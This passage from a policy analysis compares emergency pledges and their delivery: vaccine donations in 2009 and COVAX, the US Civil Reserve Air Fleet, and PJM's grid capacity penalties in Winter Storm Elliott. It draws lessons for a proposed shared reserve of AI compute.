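Suppose an operation costs €200 million and each of 27 members gains €20 million from it, for a total gain of €540 million. If two governments on duty split the bill, each pays €100 million and loses €80 million overall, and either can veto the deployment. If all 27 members split it equally, each pays about €7.4 million and comes out ahead.

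In 2022 EU governments agreed to build a larger force of up to 5,000 troops and to reconsider which costs they should share. If they shared more of the costs, the countries on duty would have less reason to refuse, but their own soldiers would still be the ones in danger. A common fund for compute could compensate a developer more fully, because money can make up for most of what it gives up by lending chips.

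## Vaccine pledges in the pandemics of 2009 and 2020

In a pandemic, every government faces the same emergency, whereas most of the governments that refused troops for Rwanda had no emergency of their own. Vaccine pledges are therefore the clearest real case of the correlated demand in the invented example of five AI developers. In 2009, and again from 2020, governments and manufacturers promised vaccine to poorer countries through the World Health Organization (WHO) and its partners, but most of it came late.

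### What donors promised in 2009

In April 2009 laboratories identified a new influenza virus, H1N1, which became known as swine flu. The manufacturers GlaxoSmithKline and Sanofi Pasteur had already pledged WHO 110 million doses of vaccine against H5N1 bird flu, though without any legal agreement. WHO's *Strengthening response to pandemics and other public-health emergencies* (2011), a review committee's report on the response, records that the companies agreed to switch their pledge to H1N1 and raise it to 150 million doses.

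WHO also asked manufacturers to reserve 10 percent of their vaccine for UN agencies to acquire as it was produced. Many had little to offer because rich countries had bought their output in advance. According to the People's Health Movement, a network of health campaigners, manufacturers had allotted almost all of the first billion doses to 12 wealthy countries with advance orders.

Nine governments made pledges in September 2009: Australia, Brazil, Britain, France, Italy, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United States. The US had ordered 195 million doses and promised 10 percent of them, or 19.5 million. BioCentury's *U.S., others to donate flu vaccines* (2009) reports that the White House expected to have enough left for every American who wanted a dose. Susan Rice, the US ambassador to the UN, said a fast global response would protect all countries, according to PBS (2009). At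 the time, 85 of WHO's 193 member states had told the agency they had no access to the vaccine.

Pledges eventually reached about 200 million doses. IFPMA, the manufacturers' trade association, said that manufacturers had committed more than 80 percent of them (*Research-based pharmaceutical industry welcomes main conclusions of 2009 flu pandemic response*, 2011).

### The US decision to wait

The H1N1 vaccine was late for everyone. The first doses were ready in late September, 20 weeks after scientists isolated the virus, and manufacturing delays then held up American supplies. The US expected 40 million doses by the end of October, but KFF's *U.S. Won't Donate H1N1 Vaccine To Developing Countries Until 'At-Risk' Americans Receive Vaccine* reports that it was about 10 million short.

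On 28 October 2009 Kathleen Sebelius, the US health secretary, said the country would not donate any vaccine until at-risk Americans had received theirs. She said the priority was "getting the vaccine to citizens in this country" (Space Daily, *Americans first before US donates H1N1 flu vaccine*, 2009). Infections in the United States and much of Europe peaked that October and November, so donor countries needed the doses most just as they became available.

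The US had promised a share of its supply but no delivery date. If it had given away 10 percent of each batch, it would have donated 3 million of its first 30 million doses by the end of October, more than WHO had delivered from all donors by the following March. But WHO could not have shipped them in October because it had not yet signed an agreement with any donor, so the US decision probably caused less of the delay than the headlines implied.

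### What arrived, and when

By 19 November 2009, 16 countries had distributed about 80 million doses, mostly to their own populations, according to a WHO briefing note (2009). The donation programme had delivered none by then. The March figure in this table comes from the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy (2010), the August figure from WHO's *H1N1 Pandemic Vaccine Deployment Update* (2010), and the others from WHO's review committee.

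| Date | Donated doses delivered | Share of the 200 million pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2009 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 March 2010 | 2.2 million | 1% |
| 31 May 2010 | 38.8 million | 19% |
| 1 August 2010 | 60.5 million | 30% |
| End of the programme, September 2010 | 78 million | 39% |

None of the pledged doses arrived before the autumn peak in 2009. By the time WHO declared the pandemic over on 10 August 2010, it had delivered less than a third of them. Bangladesh, the largest recipient, had received its latest shipment on 30 July, and WHO planned to send another 15.3 million doses to 18 countries that August. The late doses still had some value because the virus kept circulating, but they could not protect health workers during the worst months.

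Donors became more generous as their own need fell. PBS (2010) reported on 7 January that none of the pledging countries had delivered yet. That same week, France, which had vaccinated about 5 million people, was cancelling 50 million of the 94 million doses it had ordered, and Germany and the Netherlands planned to sell their surplus. In April, IP-Watch (2010) found rich countries disposing of vaccine while poorer ones still reported shortages.

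Paperwork caused much of the delay. WHO expected to need agreements with at least four manufacturers, a dozen donor governments and almost 100 recipients, and it negotiated first with GlaxoSmithKline to produce a template. Talks began in late July, and the company signed on 9 November. The US signed on 16 December, Australia on 22 December, and France in January. Britain, which had pledged in September, signed on 28 May 2010. Signed agreements covered only 122.5 million of the 200 million pledged doses, and WHO delivered 64 percent of those.

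The recipients were not ready either. Each had to sign an agreement that covered liability and submit a plan for using the vaccine. By the end of May, only 19 of 44 eligible African countries had received any, mostly because the others had not finished their plans. Afghanistan was among the first three countries chosen in December, according to CIDRAP's *Three Asian countries top list to get donated H1N1 vaccine* (2009), but its doses did not arrive until 22 February.

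WHO did much better with antiviral drugs, which treat people who already have influenza. It had a stockpile ready to ship and sent more than 3 million courses of treatment to 72 countries. The WHO review committee credits advance preparation for the speed of delivery. No donor had to decide during the emergency whether it could spare the drugs. Nobody could have stockpiled an H1N1 vaccine beforehand, because none existed until months into the pandemic. Chips are more like the antivirals, since a developer can set them aside before anyone needs them.

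### COVAX and its two billion doses

When COVID-19 arrived, WHO and its partners tried to avoid depending on leftover doses by buying vaccine themselves. In April 2020 they set up COVAX, which brought together WHO, UNICEF, and two international vaccine organisations, Gavi and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations. COVAX would use money from many governments to order several vaccines before anyone knew which would work, then share out the successful ones. Any country could order through it, and lower-income countries would get their doses free. It aimed to supply enough for 20 percent of people in low- and middle-income countries, starting with health workers and those at high risk, according to Vaccines Today.

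By October 2020, 184 countries had joined COVAX, according to Wikipedia. Members could still make their own deals with manufacturers, and many rich governments did, so COVAX had to compete with its own members for the same vaccine. *Covax delivers one billionth COVID-19 vaccine dose*, an AFP report from January 2022, attributes COVAX's shortfall to rich countries that paid high prices and hoarded doses.

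COVAX promised 100 million doses by the end of March 2021 and reached that number on 6 July, 97 days late. Its target for the end of the year was 2 billion. Press Herald (2022) reports that it had delivered roughly 910 million by 30 December, about a third of them that month. The later totals come from Gavi and from UNICEF's *COVID-19 vaccinations shift to regular immunisation as COVAX draws to a close* (2023).

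| Date | Total delivered | Share of the 2 billion due by the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July 2021 | 100 million | 5% |
| Mid-August 2021 | 200 million | 10% |
| End of November 2021 | about 600 million | 30% |
| 30 December 2021 | 910 million | 46% |
| End of 2022 | nearly 1.9 billion | nearly 95% |
| End of 2023 | nearly 2 billion | nearly 100% |

COVAX delivered about 910 million doses in 2021, roughly a billion in 2022, and at most about 100 million in 2023. It had delivered less than half of its target by the date it had set itself, although the total in the last row comes close to that target. In mid-January 2022, 36 WHO member states had still vaccinated less than 10 percent of their people, according to Health Policy Watch (2022).

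Late doses did more good in 2020's pandemic than in 2009's because COVID-19 kept killing people for years. COVAX's partners estimate that it prevented 2.7 million deaths in lower-income countries. By the time COVAX closed, 57 percent of people in those countries had received two doses, compared with 67 percent worldwide. A late delivery helps more in a long emergency than in a short one, so a planner who doesn't know how long the emergency will last should care more about the first month's deliveries than the final total.

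### India's export halt and doses close to expiry

COVAX's most important early supplier was the Serum Institute of India, which made the AstraZeneca vaccine under licence. In March 2021 India entered a severe second wave, and by late April it was recording more than 300,000 new cases a day. The government held back vaccine exports to keep the doses for Indians. The Serum Institute did not resume shipments to COVAX until late November, which helps explain why so much of the year's total came in December.

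COVAX had an agreement with the manufacturer, but the company could not ship vaccine that its government barred from export. WHO later listed "borders and supply being locked" among the causes of COVAX's shortfall, along with hoarding and companies' failure to share licences and know-how.

Doses donated by rich countries filled part of the gap, but many arrived with little notice and only weeks before they expired. In November 2021 COVAX and African health bodies asked donors to send doses with at least ten weeks of shelf life left on arrival.

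A hypothetical example shows why ten weeks matter. A country receives one million doses, needs two weeks to move them to its clinics, and can then give 80,000 doses a week. If the vaccine expires eight weeks after arrival, the country can use 480,000 doses and has to destroy the rest. If it has 14 weeks, it can use 960,000. The donor reports a million doses delivered in both cases, but the share delivered in usable form is 48 percent in the first and 96 percent in the second. Compute credits lose value in much the same way if they expire before researchers can prepare their experiments.

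### A share of production, promised in advance

After 2009, WHO's members tried to settle in advance who would get vaccine in the next pandemic. The review committee had recommended advance agreements and warned that obligations without a legal framework were unlikely to last.

Poorer countries had something to bargain with, because manufacturers need samples of a new virus to make a vaccine. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing its bird flu samples with WHO's laboratories, objecting that companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not get. In 2011 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which links sample sharing to vaccine access. Vaccine manufacturers that use samples from WHO's laboratories sign contracts with WHO, choosing from a list of commitments. For example, they can promise to donate at least 10 percent of their pandemic vaccine as they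 produce it, or to reserve at least 10 percent for WHO at affordable prices. The contracts covered only influenza, so they did not apply to COVID-19 vaccines, and they remain untested because there has been no influenza pandemic since.

The words "real-time production" are important in such a contract because they entitle WHO to its share of each batch. Suppose a factory makes 100 million doses a month for six months, and WHO is to receive 120 million. The table compares a promise to deliver a fifth of each batch with a promise to deliver WHO's doses once the home government has received its 480 million.

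| Millions of doses WHO has received by the end of | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of each batch | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| Home orders first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 120 |

WHO gets the same total under both terms, but if the epidemic peaks in month three, WHO has 60 million doses by then under the real-time term and none under the other. A developer could use the same kind of term for compute by promising a percentage of its chips for every day of an emergency. Outside researchers would then have some capacity immediately, even if the developer kept most of its chips.

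The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted on 20 May 2025, would extend this approach to other diseases and double the share. Participating manufacturers would sign contracts giving WHO "rapid access targeting 20%" of their real-time production of vaccines, treatments and tests in a pandemic emergency. The partisan Canadian outlet Rebel News quotes that wording in *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026). Manufacturers would donate at least 10 percent of production and reserve the rest of WHO's share at affordable prices. WHO would distribute the products based on public health risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries (Gazeta News, *Pandemias*, 2026).

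"Targeting" 20 percent is weaker than promising a flat 20 percent, because a company that falls short could argue that it had aimed for the full amount. The agreement also leaves the definition of a participating manufacturer to its annex. If large producers can stay out, 20 percent of the participants' output could be a small share of the world's.

The annex was still unfinished at the end of 2026, and the agreement cannot open for signature without it. Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026, and a ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. The new target is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex by May 2027* (2026). Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that three more rounds are due between January and March. Ramakrishnan's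 *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that a note in the draft leaves open whether the new system will exclude influenza.

Negotiators disagree most about how strictly contracts should bind the companies. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) describes a September session at which almost every regional group asked for standard contracts. African countries want manufacturers to sign before getting access to data on a pathogen. Guyana, speaking for several Caribbean states, did not want to depend on "ad hoc negotiations at a moment when certainty and solidarity are most needed". The European Union opposes such contracts, and its chief negotiator has criticised the "transactional approach" behind them.

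Making access to virus samples depend on a contract risks delay, which is mainly a reason to sign the contract early. In 2009 laboratories published the virus's genetic sequence within days and sent samples to manufacturers by 8 May, and a dispute over terms at that point would have delayed the vaccine for everyone. Once a sequence is public, a company also needs WHO's samples less, and poorer countries have little left to offer in return.

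### Whether a contract would survive an export ban

A supply contract can secure doses for WHO that other customers would otherwise buy. Advance orders did this for rich countries in 2009, leaving manufacturers with little to sell to UN agencies even after WHO's director-general and the UN secretary-general had appealed to the companies' chief executives in person. Similar contracts for a tenth of production would have given WHO a claim to the early doses instead of a place behind everyone who had already ordered.

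An export ban is harder to overcome by contract, because the government imposing it has not signed the contract. WHO's contract raises the expected penalty for refusing to deliver, but a ban penalizes delivery, and the government can stop the shipment at the border. Supply contracts also commonly excuse a company from delivering when the law prevents it. A contract with the manufacturer alone would therefore probably not secure delivery during a ban.

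The host government would have to promise not to block the exports, and even a treaty might not be enough. World trade rules generally forbid export bans but allow temporary ones to relieve a critical shortage of essential goods, and most vaccine shortages in a pandemic fit that description. In 2009 governments were already bound by the International Health Regulations, which require a country to inform WHO and give its reasons if it imposes stricter travel or trade measures than WHO recommends. The review committee found that apparently no country that significantly disrupted travel or trade had volunteered this information. The regulations carry no enforceable sanctions. The United States, home to several large manufacturers, also left WHO in January 2026 and is unlikely to join the agreement soon.

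It may be more practical to limit the damage from a single ban. If WHO contracts for equal amounts from factories in five countries, one country's ban removes a fifth of its supply. COVAX lost a far larger share because it relied so heavily on one Indian company in the first half of 2021. Several governments may still impose bans in the same month, so spreading contracts across countries helps most when the disease reaches those countries at different times. Goods already stored abroad are safer, as the antiviral stockpile was, but a new vaccine can't be in storage when the first wave begins.

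Promises about AI have the same weakness, as the US export controls on Anthropic's models showed in June 2026. A government could also order a developer to keep its chips for national use in an emergency. A shared reserve would be less vulnerable if some of its chips were in other countries, although those governments could seize them too.

### Whose people come first

Governments can make a serious case for keeping scarce vaccine. They answer to their own populations, whose taxes paid for the doses and who have nobody else to protect them. In that statement, Sebelius put only at-risk Americans, rather than everyone in the country, ahead of recipients abroad, and there was too little vaccine even for those at risk. A government that exported doses while its own pregnant women and nurses went without might also lose the public support it needs for any later donation.

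This defence is strongest for the first doses. A health worker in Kenya needs protection at least as much as a healthy young adult in France, and the French government's special duty to its citizens does not make every use at home more urgent than every use abroad. France had ordered 94 million doses and given vaccine to about 5 million people by January. It could have released a tenth of its order months earlier without depriving any of those people.

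But France did not know this in the autumn of 2009. The review committee notes that the pandemic's severity was still very uncertain when countries had to order vaccine. A government that expected many deaths had good reason to keep spare doses, and would have looked reckless if it had given them away and the virus had turned out worse.

But the donors had also chosen to promise vaccine, and recipients may plan around a pledge, for instance by looking less hard for other suppliers. If the US meant to serve its at-risk groups first, it could have put that condition in the pledge, and WHO could have counted those 19.5 million doses as a late contribution instead of an early one. The pledge would have looked less generous in September, but WHO would have known by then that it needed doses from somewhere else.

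An AI developer can claim the same priority, but with less justification. Its customers and shareholders have claims on its chips, but they would mostly lose money or time if the chips went elsewhere. A developer that needed its compute to contain its own dangerous model would have as strong a case as any government, and everyone would be better off if the chips went there first. A pledge could name that use in advance as a valid reason to refuse, and rule out ordinary training as one.

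## Airliners on call for the US military

The US military has had standing agreements with commercial airlines since the 1950s and has used them in three emergencies, whereas WHO's contracts with vaccine makers have not yet been tested in an influenza pandemic. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, airlines commit aircraft and crews to carry troops and cargo when the military's own transport planes are not enough. In return, they can compete for the military's ordinary transport business. The planners of the National Strategic Computing Reserve used this fleet as one of their models.

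The programme exists because the military needed airliners quickly when the Korean War began in 1950 but took too long to agree contracts with their owners, according to *The Civil Reserve Air Fleet and Operation Desert Shield/Desert Storm*, a study for the research organisation RAND (Chenoweth, 1993). In 1951 President Truman ordered officials to plan an arrangement with terms settled in advance.

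### What an airline commits

Each airline's contract specifies the number and types of aircraft it will provide, with four crews per aircraft. The airline still operates them during a call, while the military decides where they fly and what they carry.

The four crews cannot include anyone with duties in the National Guard or military reserves, because the same war could call them up for military service. Without this rule, planners might count one pilot twice. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, found that airlines usually kept more crews than the contract required, and one had ten per aircraft. A pledge of AI evaluators would need a similar rule, since two developers could count on the same six people.

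The military calls up aircraft in stages, and each stage in this table includes the aircraft from the stages above it. The 1990 figures come from Chenoweth and the 2002 figures from GAO.

| Stage | Who could call it in 1990 | Notice | Aircraft, July 1990 | Aircraft, October 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | the commander of military airlift | 24 hours | 38 | 78 |
| II | the Secretary of Defense | 24 hours | 187 | 291 |
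| III | the Secretary of Defense, after the President or Congress declares an emergency | 48 hours | 506 | 927 |

Stage I takes only a handful of aircraft from any one airline, and Stage II still lets airlines run their normal business, but Stage III would seriously disrupt it. The Air Mobility Command, which manages the fleet, doesn't let an airline commit all its aircraft, so that airlines don't depend too heavily on government work.

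Airlines earn points for the number and type of aircraft they commit, and the points determine how much of the military's peacetime business they can bid for. That business was worth $572 million in fiscal year 2001 and $1.28 billion in 2002, when the war in Afghanistan increased demand. Airlines receive no payment for standing by, so their reward is the profit on this work, which they earn whether or not the military ever calls up their aircraft.

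### The first call, 1990 to 1991

For 38 years the military did not call on the fleet. GAO's *Emergency Airlift* (1986) described tests of the programme as very limited and the airlines' ability to meet its needs as uncertain.

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The US military relied at first on airlines that volunteered, and at least 18 commercial aircraft were already flying for it when it activated Stage I on 17 August. The call covered 17 passenger and 21 cargo aircraft. On 17 January 1991, minutes after the air war began, the military activated Stage II without warning. It could then call on 77 passenger and 39 cargo aircraft in total, but it asked only for the additional cargo aircraft. The airlines kept the other 60 passenger jets until the military began to bring troops home in the spring. Both activations ended in May.

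Chenoweth counts more than 5,000 missions by commercial aircraft, which carried over 60 percent of the troops and 25 percent of the cargo that went by air. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet* (1992) puts the shares at 67 and 22 percent. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *August 17, 1990*, the airlines carried 726,000 passengers and 230,000 tons of cargo for $1.4 billion.

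These totals show that the fleet was very useful, but they don't give a delivery rate, because they count missions instead of aircraft that reported within 24 hours. They also include volunteers, who supplied almost as many of the cargo aircraft as the call-up did. Chenoweth's chronology mentions no airline that refused. Early in the war, however, some crews aborted missions because they could not get information about threats in flight.

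### What the airlines stood to lose

In late November or early December 1990, the military asked the airlines how they would react to a Stage II call. The airlines wanted a delay because they needed their best cargo aircraft for the Christmas season. Some of the officials Chenoweth interviewed thought lobbying had helped prevent a December call. The Air Mobility Command said it had not needed the extra cargo aircraft until January. If the airlines did influence the date, they avoided a call they might otherwise have had to refuse, and a record of their responses to calls would not show that influence.

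The passenger airlines had less reason to want a delay. The Gulf crisis reduced air travel and raised fuel prices, so their jets were worth less to them. This is the opposite of correlated demand, so the fleet's success is weaker evidence that a reserve of compute would work. An AI crisis would reduce developers' own need for compute only if they paused their training or customers used less AI.

An airline that gives up aircraft may also lose customers to rivals that keep theirs. Chenoweth reports this concern without estimating the loss. Planners try to include at least one aircraft in Stage I from every airline that offers some, but six airlines still flew half of all the missions. Federal Express flew 560 and Delta flew 26.

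The military also used some aircraft badly. It paid for completed missions, so while an aircraft sat waiting for cargo, its airline earned nothing from the military and lost commercial revenue. LMI, a research institute that studied the call-up for the Pentagon, found that the military did not necessarily need every aircraft in a stage and did not always make full use of the airlines' aircraft. Some people suspected the airlines of making excessive profits. The airlines denied it, and there was too little data to settle the matter.

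Insurance was an immediate problem because a new wide-body aircraft cost more than $100 million and some insurers cancelled their policies as soon as the military activated the fleet. The government had two insurance programmes in separate departments, and neither took effect automatically when the military called up the fleet. The main war-risk programme did not cover flights within the United States or accidents during refuelling. At first, officials reportedly asked for up to three price quotes for each mission and aircraft, but within weeks they were approving longer periods of cover. Several airlines said these problems had kept them from volunteering more aircraft before the call-up. A developer that lent compute or an unreleased model would also need to know who pays if the borrower leaks or damages something.

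### Aircraft the military could not call

Dividing the fleet into stages protected the airlines but put some useful aircraft out of reach. The 31 aircraft intended for evacuating the wounded belonged only to Stage III, which the military did not want to activate. It negotiated with three airlines to lend such aircraft voluntarily, but the war ended before they had agreed on liability and payment. The aircraft were not ready anyway, because each needed a kit to turn it into a flying hospital ward and only one prototype existed when the crisis began. Casualties were low, so the shortage did little harm. The Air Mobility Command later moved these aircraft to Stage II.

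European allies had also agreed to provide airliners, but only for the defence of Europe. The agreements did not cover the Gulf, so the military had to negotiate with foreign airlines one at a time. It signed contracts with two and never used them.

A compute reserve could avoid some of these problems if its users could call for chips, engineers or model access separately. The military did something similar in January 1991, when it called up only the cargo aircraft from Stage II. The conditions for calling on the reserve would also need to cover more kinds of emergency than the one its designers had in mind.

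### How the airlines and the military adjusted

After the war, airlines thought further calls were more likely and knew better what a call would cost them. GAO's *Military Airlift* (1992) reports that some suggested they might reduce their participation, at a time when the peacetime business they received for participating was shrinking. By July 1993, airlines had 476 aircraft in the fleet, 6 percent fewer than the 506 in 1990.

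The new contract dealt with the complaint about waiting by guaranteeing payment for eight hours a day for each activated aircraft, for up to 30 days, whether or not it flew. An airline whose aircraft flew five hours a day for 30 days would be paid for 240 hours instead of 150. The renewed war-risk programme also covered the domestic parts of military missions. The airlines suggested that, in return for their commitments, Air Force planes could carry commercial cargo for them at Christmas, but the Air Force did not want to enter the market or put extra hours on ageing aircraft.

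In 1992 the military expected its peacetime business with the fleet to fall from $475 million that year to $320 million in 1995. GAO's 2002 report gives an average of more than $611 million a year for 1992 to 1997. The two sets of figures may not count the same contracts, but the business probably didn't collapse. By October 2002 airlines had committed 927 aircraft, almost twice as many as in 1993.

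Airlines that earned the reward did not always get it. In the first ten months of fiscal year 2002, Boeing 747s flew 94 percent of the peacetime missions that used wide-body cargo aircraft. One airline with more than 100 smaller wide-body aircraft held 41 percent of the points for cargo carriers but got about 4 percent of the cargo business. Another held 7 percent of the points and got 37 percent of the business with its 747-type aircraft. The military said it needed the 747's capacity of 90 tons, although over 40 percent of the 747 flights carried less than 55.7 tons. Some airlines warned that they might leave the program. An AI developer that pledged chips in return for a chance at government contracts could likewise gain little if it could not supply what the government wanted.

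In 2007 the Defense Department proposed raising the limit on how much business it could guarantee airlines at the start of each year, and the Congressional Budget Office (2007) examined the plan. A guarantee is a better incentive than a right to bid because the airline knows part of its reward before it commits.

### Whether joining pays, and whether delivering pays

In an invented example, an airline commits twelve aircraft, and its government business earns $6 million a year more than the same aircraft would earn elsewhere. If the military calls four of them for 100 days, it pays $50,000 a day less for each than commercial flights would have earned. The airline loses $20 million from the lower pay and another $10 million because some customers stay with its rivals. Joining is profitable on average if the yearly chance of a call is below 6 ÷ 30, or 20 percent.

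| | Yearly gain | Loss from a call | Joining pays if the yearly chance of a call is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military calls four aircraft | $6 million | $30 million | 20% |
| Same call, but government business halves | $3 million | $30 million | 10% |
| Military calls all twelve | $6 million | $90 million | 6.7% |

The military called up the fleet three times between 1952 and 2021, or in about 4 percent of those years. At that rate, the airline should join in all three cases, though only by a small margin in the last. The stages matter because they make the smaller loss much more likely than the larger one.

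Once a call comes, refusing would save the airline $30 million, which equals five years of gains from government business. It has a financial reason to deliver only if it expects the lost future business and the consequences of breaking its contract to cost more than that.

For an AI developer this gap could be much wider. Suppose a call for chips would cost a developer $600 million, and the chance of a call is 5 percent a year. Extra profit of just over $30 million a year would make the pledge worthwhile, but refusing a call would save the developer $600 million, almost 20 years of that profit. When calls are rare, a reward large enough to attract pledges can be far too small to make companies honour them, so the contract also needs a penalty.

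An airline in financial trouble might care less about future business, but it might also welcome the work. Pan American flew 371 missions in 1990 and 1991 and was out of business by the time Chenoweth's study appeared.

### The calls of 2003 and 2021

The possibility of an activation can also encourage airlines to volunteer. If too few do, the military can order one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In fiscal year 2002, the war in Afghanistan required as much airlift as a Stage I activation, but airlines volunteered enough aircraft to avoid one. The number of activations therefore understates how often the military has relied on the fleet, although volunteering doesn't show how airlines respond to an order.

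In 2003 the military activated Stage I for the war in Iraq. FlightGlobal reports that the fleet drew on 22 carriers, 11 of which supplied passenger jets, and that volunteers met the demand for cargo aircraft. Stage I had included 47 passenger aircraft the previous October, which roughly indicates how many were called up but not how many flew.

The third call came during the evacuation of Afghanistan. On 22 August 2021, eight days after the airlift began, the Department of Defense (2021) activated 18 aircraft from six airlines, with no airline providing more than four. Missions began the next day, according to Host's *US begins Civil Reserve Air Fleet missions*. HSToday reports that the aircraft carried people onward from safer places rather than flying into Kabul, and that the department expected no major effect on commercial flights. The airlines responded quickly, but they had to provide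 much less than in 1990.

None of the three calls used Stage III, which would take far more aircraft than the airlines have ever had to give up at once, for a war serious enough to justify a national emergency. Nobody knows whether the airlines would deliver as reliably then. According to Aviation Week's *USAF*, the head of Air Force mobility has warned that manufacturers' failure to keep up with demand for wide-body aircraft could weaken the military's ability to rely on the fleet. An airline that cannot replace an aircraft gives up more when it lends one, as would a developer lending chips during a shortage.

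## Power plants paid to be ready: the US winter storm of December 2022

The US military gives airlines business in return for standing by, but it doesn't rely on a large penalty to make them deliver. Electricity grids in much of the United States use both payments and penalties, through capacity markets. The grid operator pays power plants in advance to be available in an emergency and charges them if they are not. In December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott tested the capacity market of PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for more than 67 million people in 13 mostly eastern states and Washington, DC.

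### How the market works

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment. If power plants can't produce enough, the grid operator has to cut off some customers to protect the rest of the grid. PJM owns no power plants, so it holds auctions to make sure enough will be available. *Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), an explainer from the Marcellus Shale Coalition, a gas industry group, describes how PJM buys capacity several years ahead. It buys enough to cover the demand it expects, plus a margin for breakdowns and extreme weather.

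The auctions measure capacity in megawatts (MW), and a large plant can produce about 1,000 MW. At the latest price of $325 per MW per day, a plant that sells 100 MW of capacity earns about $11.9 million a year for being available, on top of what it earns from selling electricity. Customers such as factories can also sell capacity by agreeing to cut their electricity use when PJM calls on them, which is called demand response. Specialist companies sign up these customers and tell PJM how much the customers can cut.

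The penalties apply when PJM declares certain kinds of emergency. PJM then measures what each plant delivers in every five-minute interval, charges those that fall short, and shares the money among those that deliver more than they are required to. According to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2023), a plant is excused only if PJM had approved its outage for planned work or maintenance, had not scheduled it to run, or had told it to produce less. Frozen equipment and a lack of fuel are not valid excuses. PJM also decides when the emergency begins, so a plant owner can't avoid the obligation to deliver by disputing that there is an emergency.

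### Thirty hours in December

To prepare for the winter, PJM rehearsed a capacity shortage in November, and a study of extreme scenarios found enough generation in all of them. According to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023), it entered 23 December with about 158,000 MW of operating capacity and a forecast peak demand of about 127,000 MW, leaving a reserve of about 30,000 MW.

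Then the temperature fell by a record 29 degrees Fahrenheit (16 degrees Celsius) in 12 hours, according to PJM. People turned up their heating while power plants broke down:

| Hour ending | Demand (MW) | Generation out of service (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 23 December, 5 a.m. | 88,237 | 13,449 |
| 1 p.m. | 115,048 | 24,032 |
| 6 p.m. | 130,856 | 33,040 |
| 10 p.m. | 133,096 | 36,054 |
| 24 December, 1 a.m. | 124,757 | 38,368 |
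| 6 a.m. | 122,172 | 46,036 |

Demand peaked at 136,010 MW that evening, 7 percent above the forecast. At 5:30 p.m. PJM told plants to exceed their normal maximum output and called on demand response. These actions started the penalty intervals. PJM ended the emergency at 11 p.m. and declared another at 4:25 the next morning.

The forecast for 24 December was also too low. Early on 23 December demand had run below forecast, and PJM's staff assumed this was a holiday effect that would last. They settled on a forecast peak of 121,723 MW, but demand reached about 130,000 MW by 8:30 a.m. PJM's report gives two figures for the highest demand later that day, 131,113 MW and about 136,000 MW.

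The larger error was in the supply forecast. PJM had expected 5 to 10 percent of generation to fail in bitter cold. On the morning of 24 December, about 47,000 MW, or 24 percent of the fleet, was unavailable.

PJM did not cut off any customers, but it came close. If it had lost another large plant or its imports from New York, it would have considered lowering the voltage across the grid, which would have saved about 1,700 MW. The only step left after that would have been to cut customers off.

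PJM's neighbours fared worse. PJM normally exports power, and on the morning of 23 December it was exporting almost 11,000 megawatts. The next day it cut more than 45,000 megawatt-hours of exports, including some with guaranteed transmission, while the Tennessee Valley Authority and Duke Energy to the south were cutting off their own customers. PJM served its own region first because the cold had raised demand in all these regions at once. Governments put their own populations first with vaccines for a similar reason.

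Heins's *NEWS PRESENTATION* reproduces slides from a joint inquiry by FERC and NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid. Unplanned outages across the eastern grid peaked at 90,500 MW, or 13 percent of the generation planners had expected in the grid's US portion. It was the fifth time in 11 years that such cold-weather outages had endangered the power supply, so plant owners had ample warning.

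### Why the promised capacity failed

Gas plants accounted for about 70 percent of PJM's outages and coal plants for about 16 percent. Most of these gas plants had frozen or broken equipment, but at the peak hour on 24 December just over 11,000 MW was out of service because of gas supply problems. PJM had expected the cold to reduce gas production in the region by 5 to 8 percent, but it fell by about 30 percent. The long holiday weekend made the shortage worse, because buyers get most of their weekend gas on Friday and little was left afterwards.

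Gas plants with more secure fuel arrangements lost much less capacity to fuel problems. These problems stopped 33.9 percent of the capacity at plants without firm supply arrangements, 13.8 percent at plants with them, and 5.6 percent at plants that could also burn a second fuel, usually oil.

PJM's penalties applied to the plants but not to the gas producers, who had made no commitment to PJM. The joint inquiry concluded that Congress or the states needed to set reliability rules for gas infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2023). A developer that pledges chips it rents from a cloud company would depend on that company as the plants depended on the gas producers.

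PJM also had poor information about which plants would work. Before the winter, owners of 99 percent of the generating capacity had confirmed completing a cold-weather checklist. Yet in 92 percent of the failures PJM got less than an hour's notice or heard only afterwards. Plants totalling 21,355 MW failed at temperatures at which their owners had said they could run. Recent use was a better guide than the owners' statements. Of the units that had not run in the previous four weeks, 70.5 percent failed during the storm. An auditor checking a reserve of chips should therefore make the developer run a job on them.

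Demand response fell even further short. On 23 December PJM called for cuts that providers had estimated at 4,336 MW and got about 1,100 MW, or 25 percent. The next morning it expected about 7,400 MW and got about 2,400 MW, or 32 percent. Part of the gap arose because the rules required a customer to bring its use down to an agreed level or keep it there, so a factory already closed for Christmas could meet its obligation without reducing its use.

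PJM also assigns some running plants to raise their output within ten minutes of a call. It called on them five times in the two days. They delivered 86 percent of the assigned increase the first time and 17 percent the last time, at 4:23 a.m. on 24 December. The storm was not the only problem, since the assigned plants had delivered about half of the increase in other calls since October 2022. One reason may be that the separate penalties for this service are small. They came to only about $1.75 million for all five calls.

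### The penalties and the settlement

Penalties for capacity failures were about a thousand times larger. By April 2023 PJM had assessed more than $1.8 billion, according to RTO Insider's *PJM* (2023). That month, FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions Subject to Condition* (2023) allowed companies to pay in nine monthly instalments with interest.

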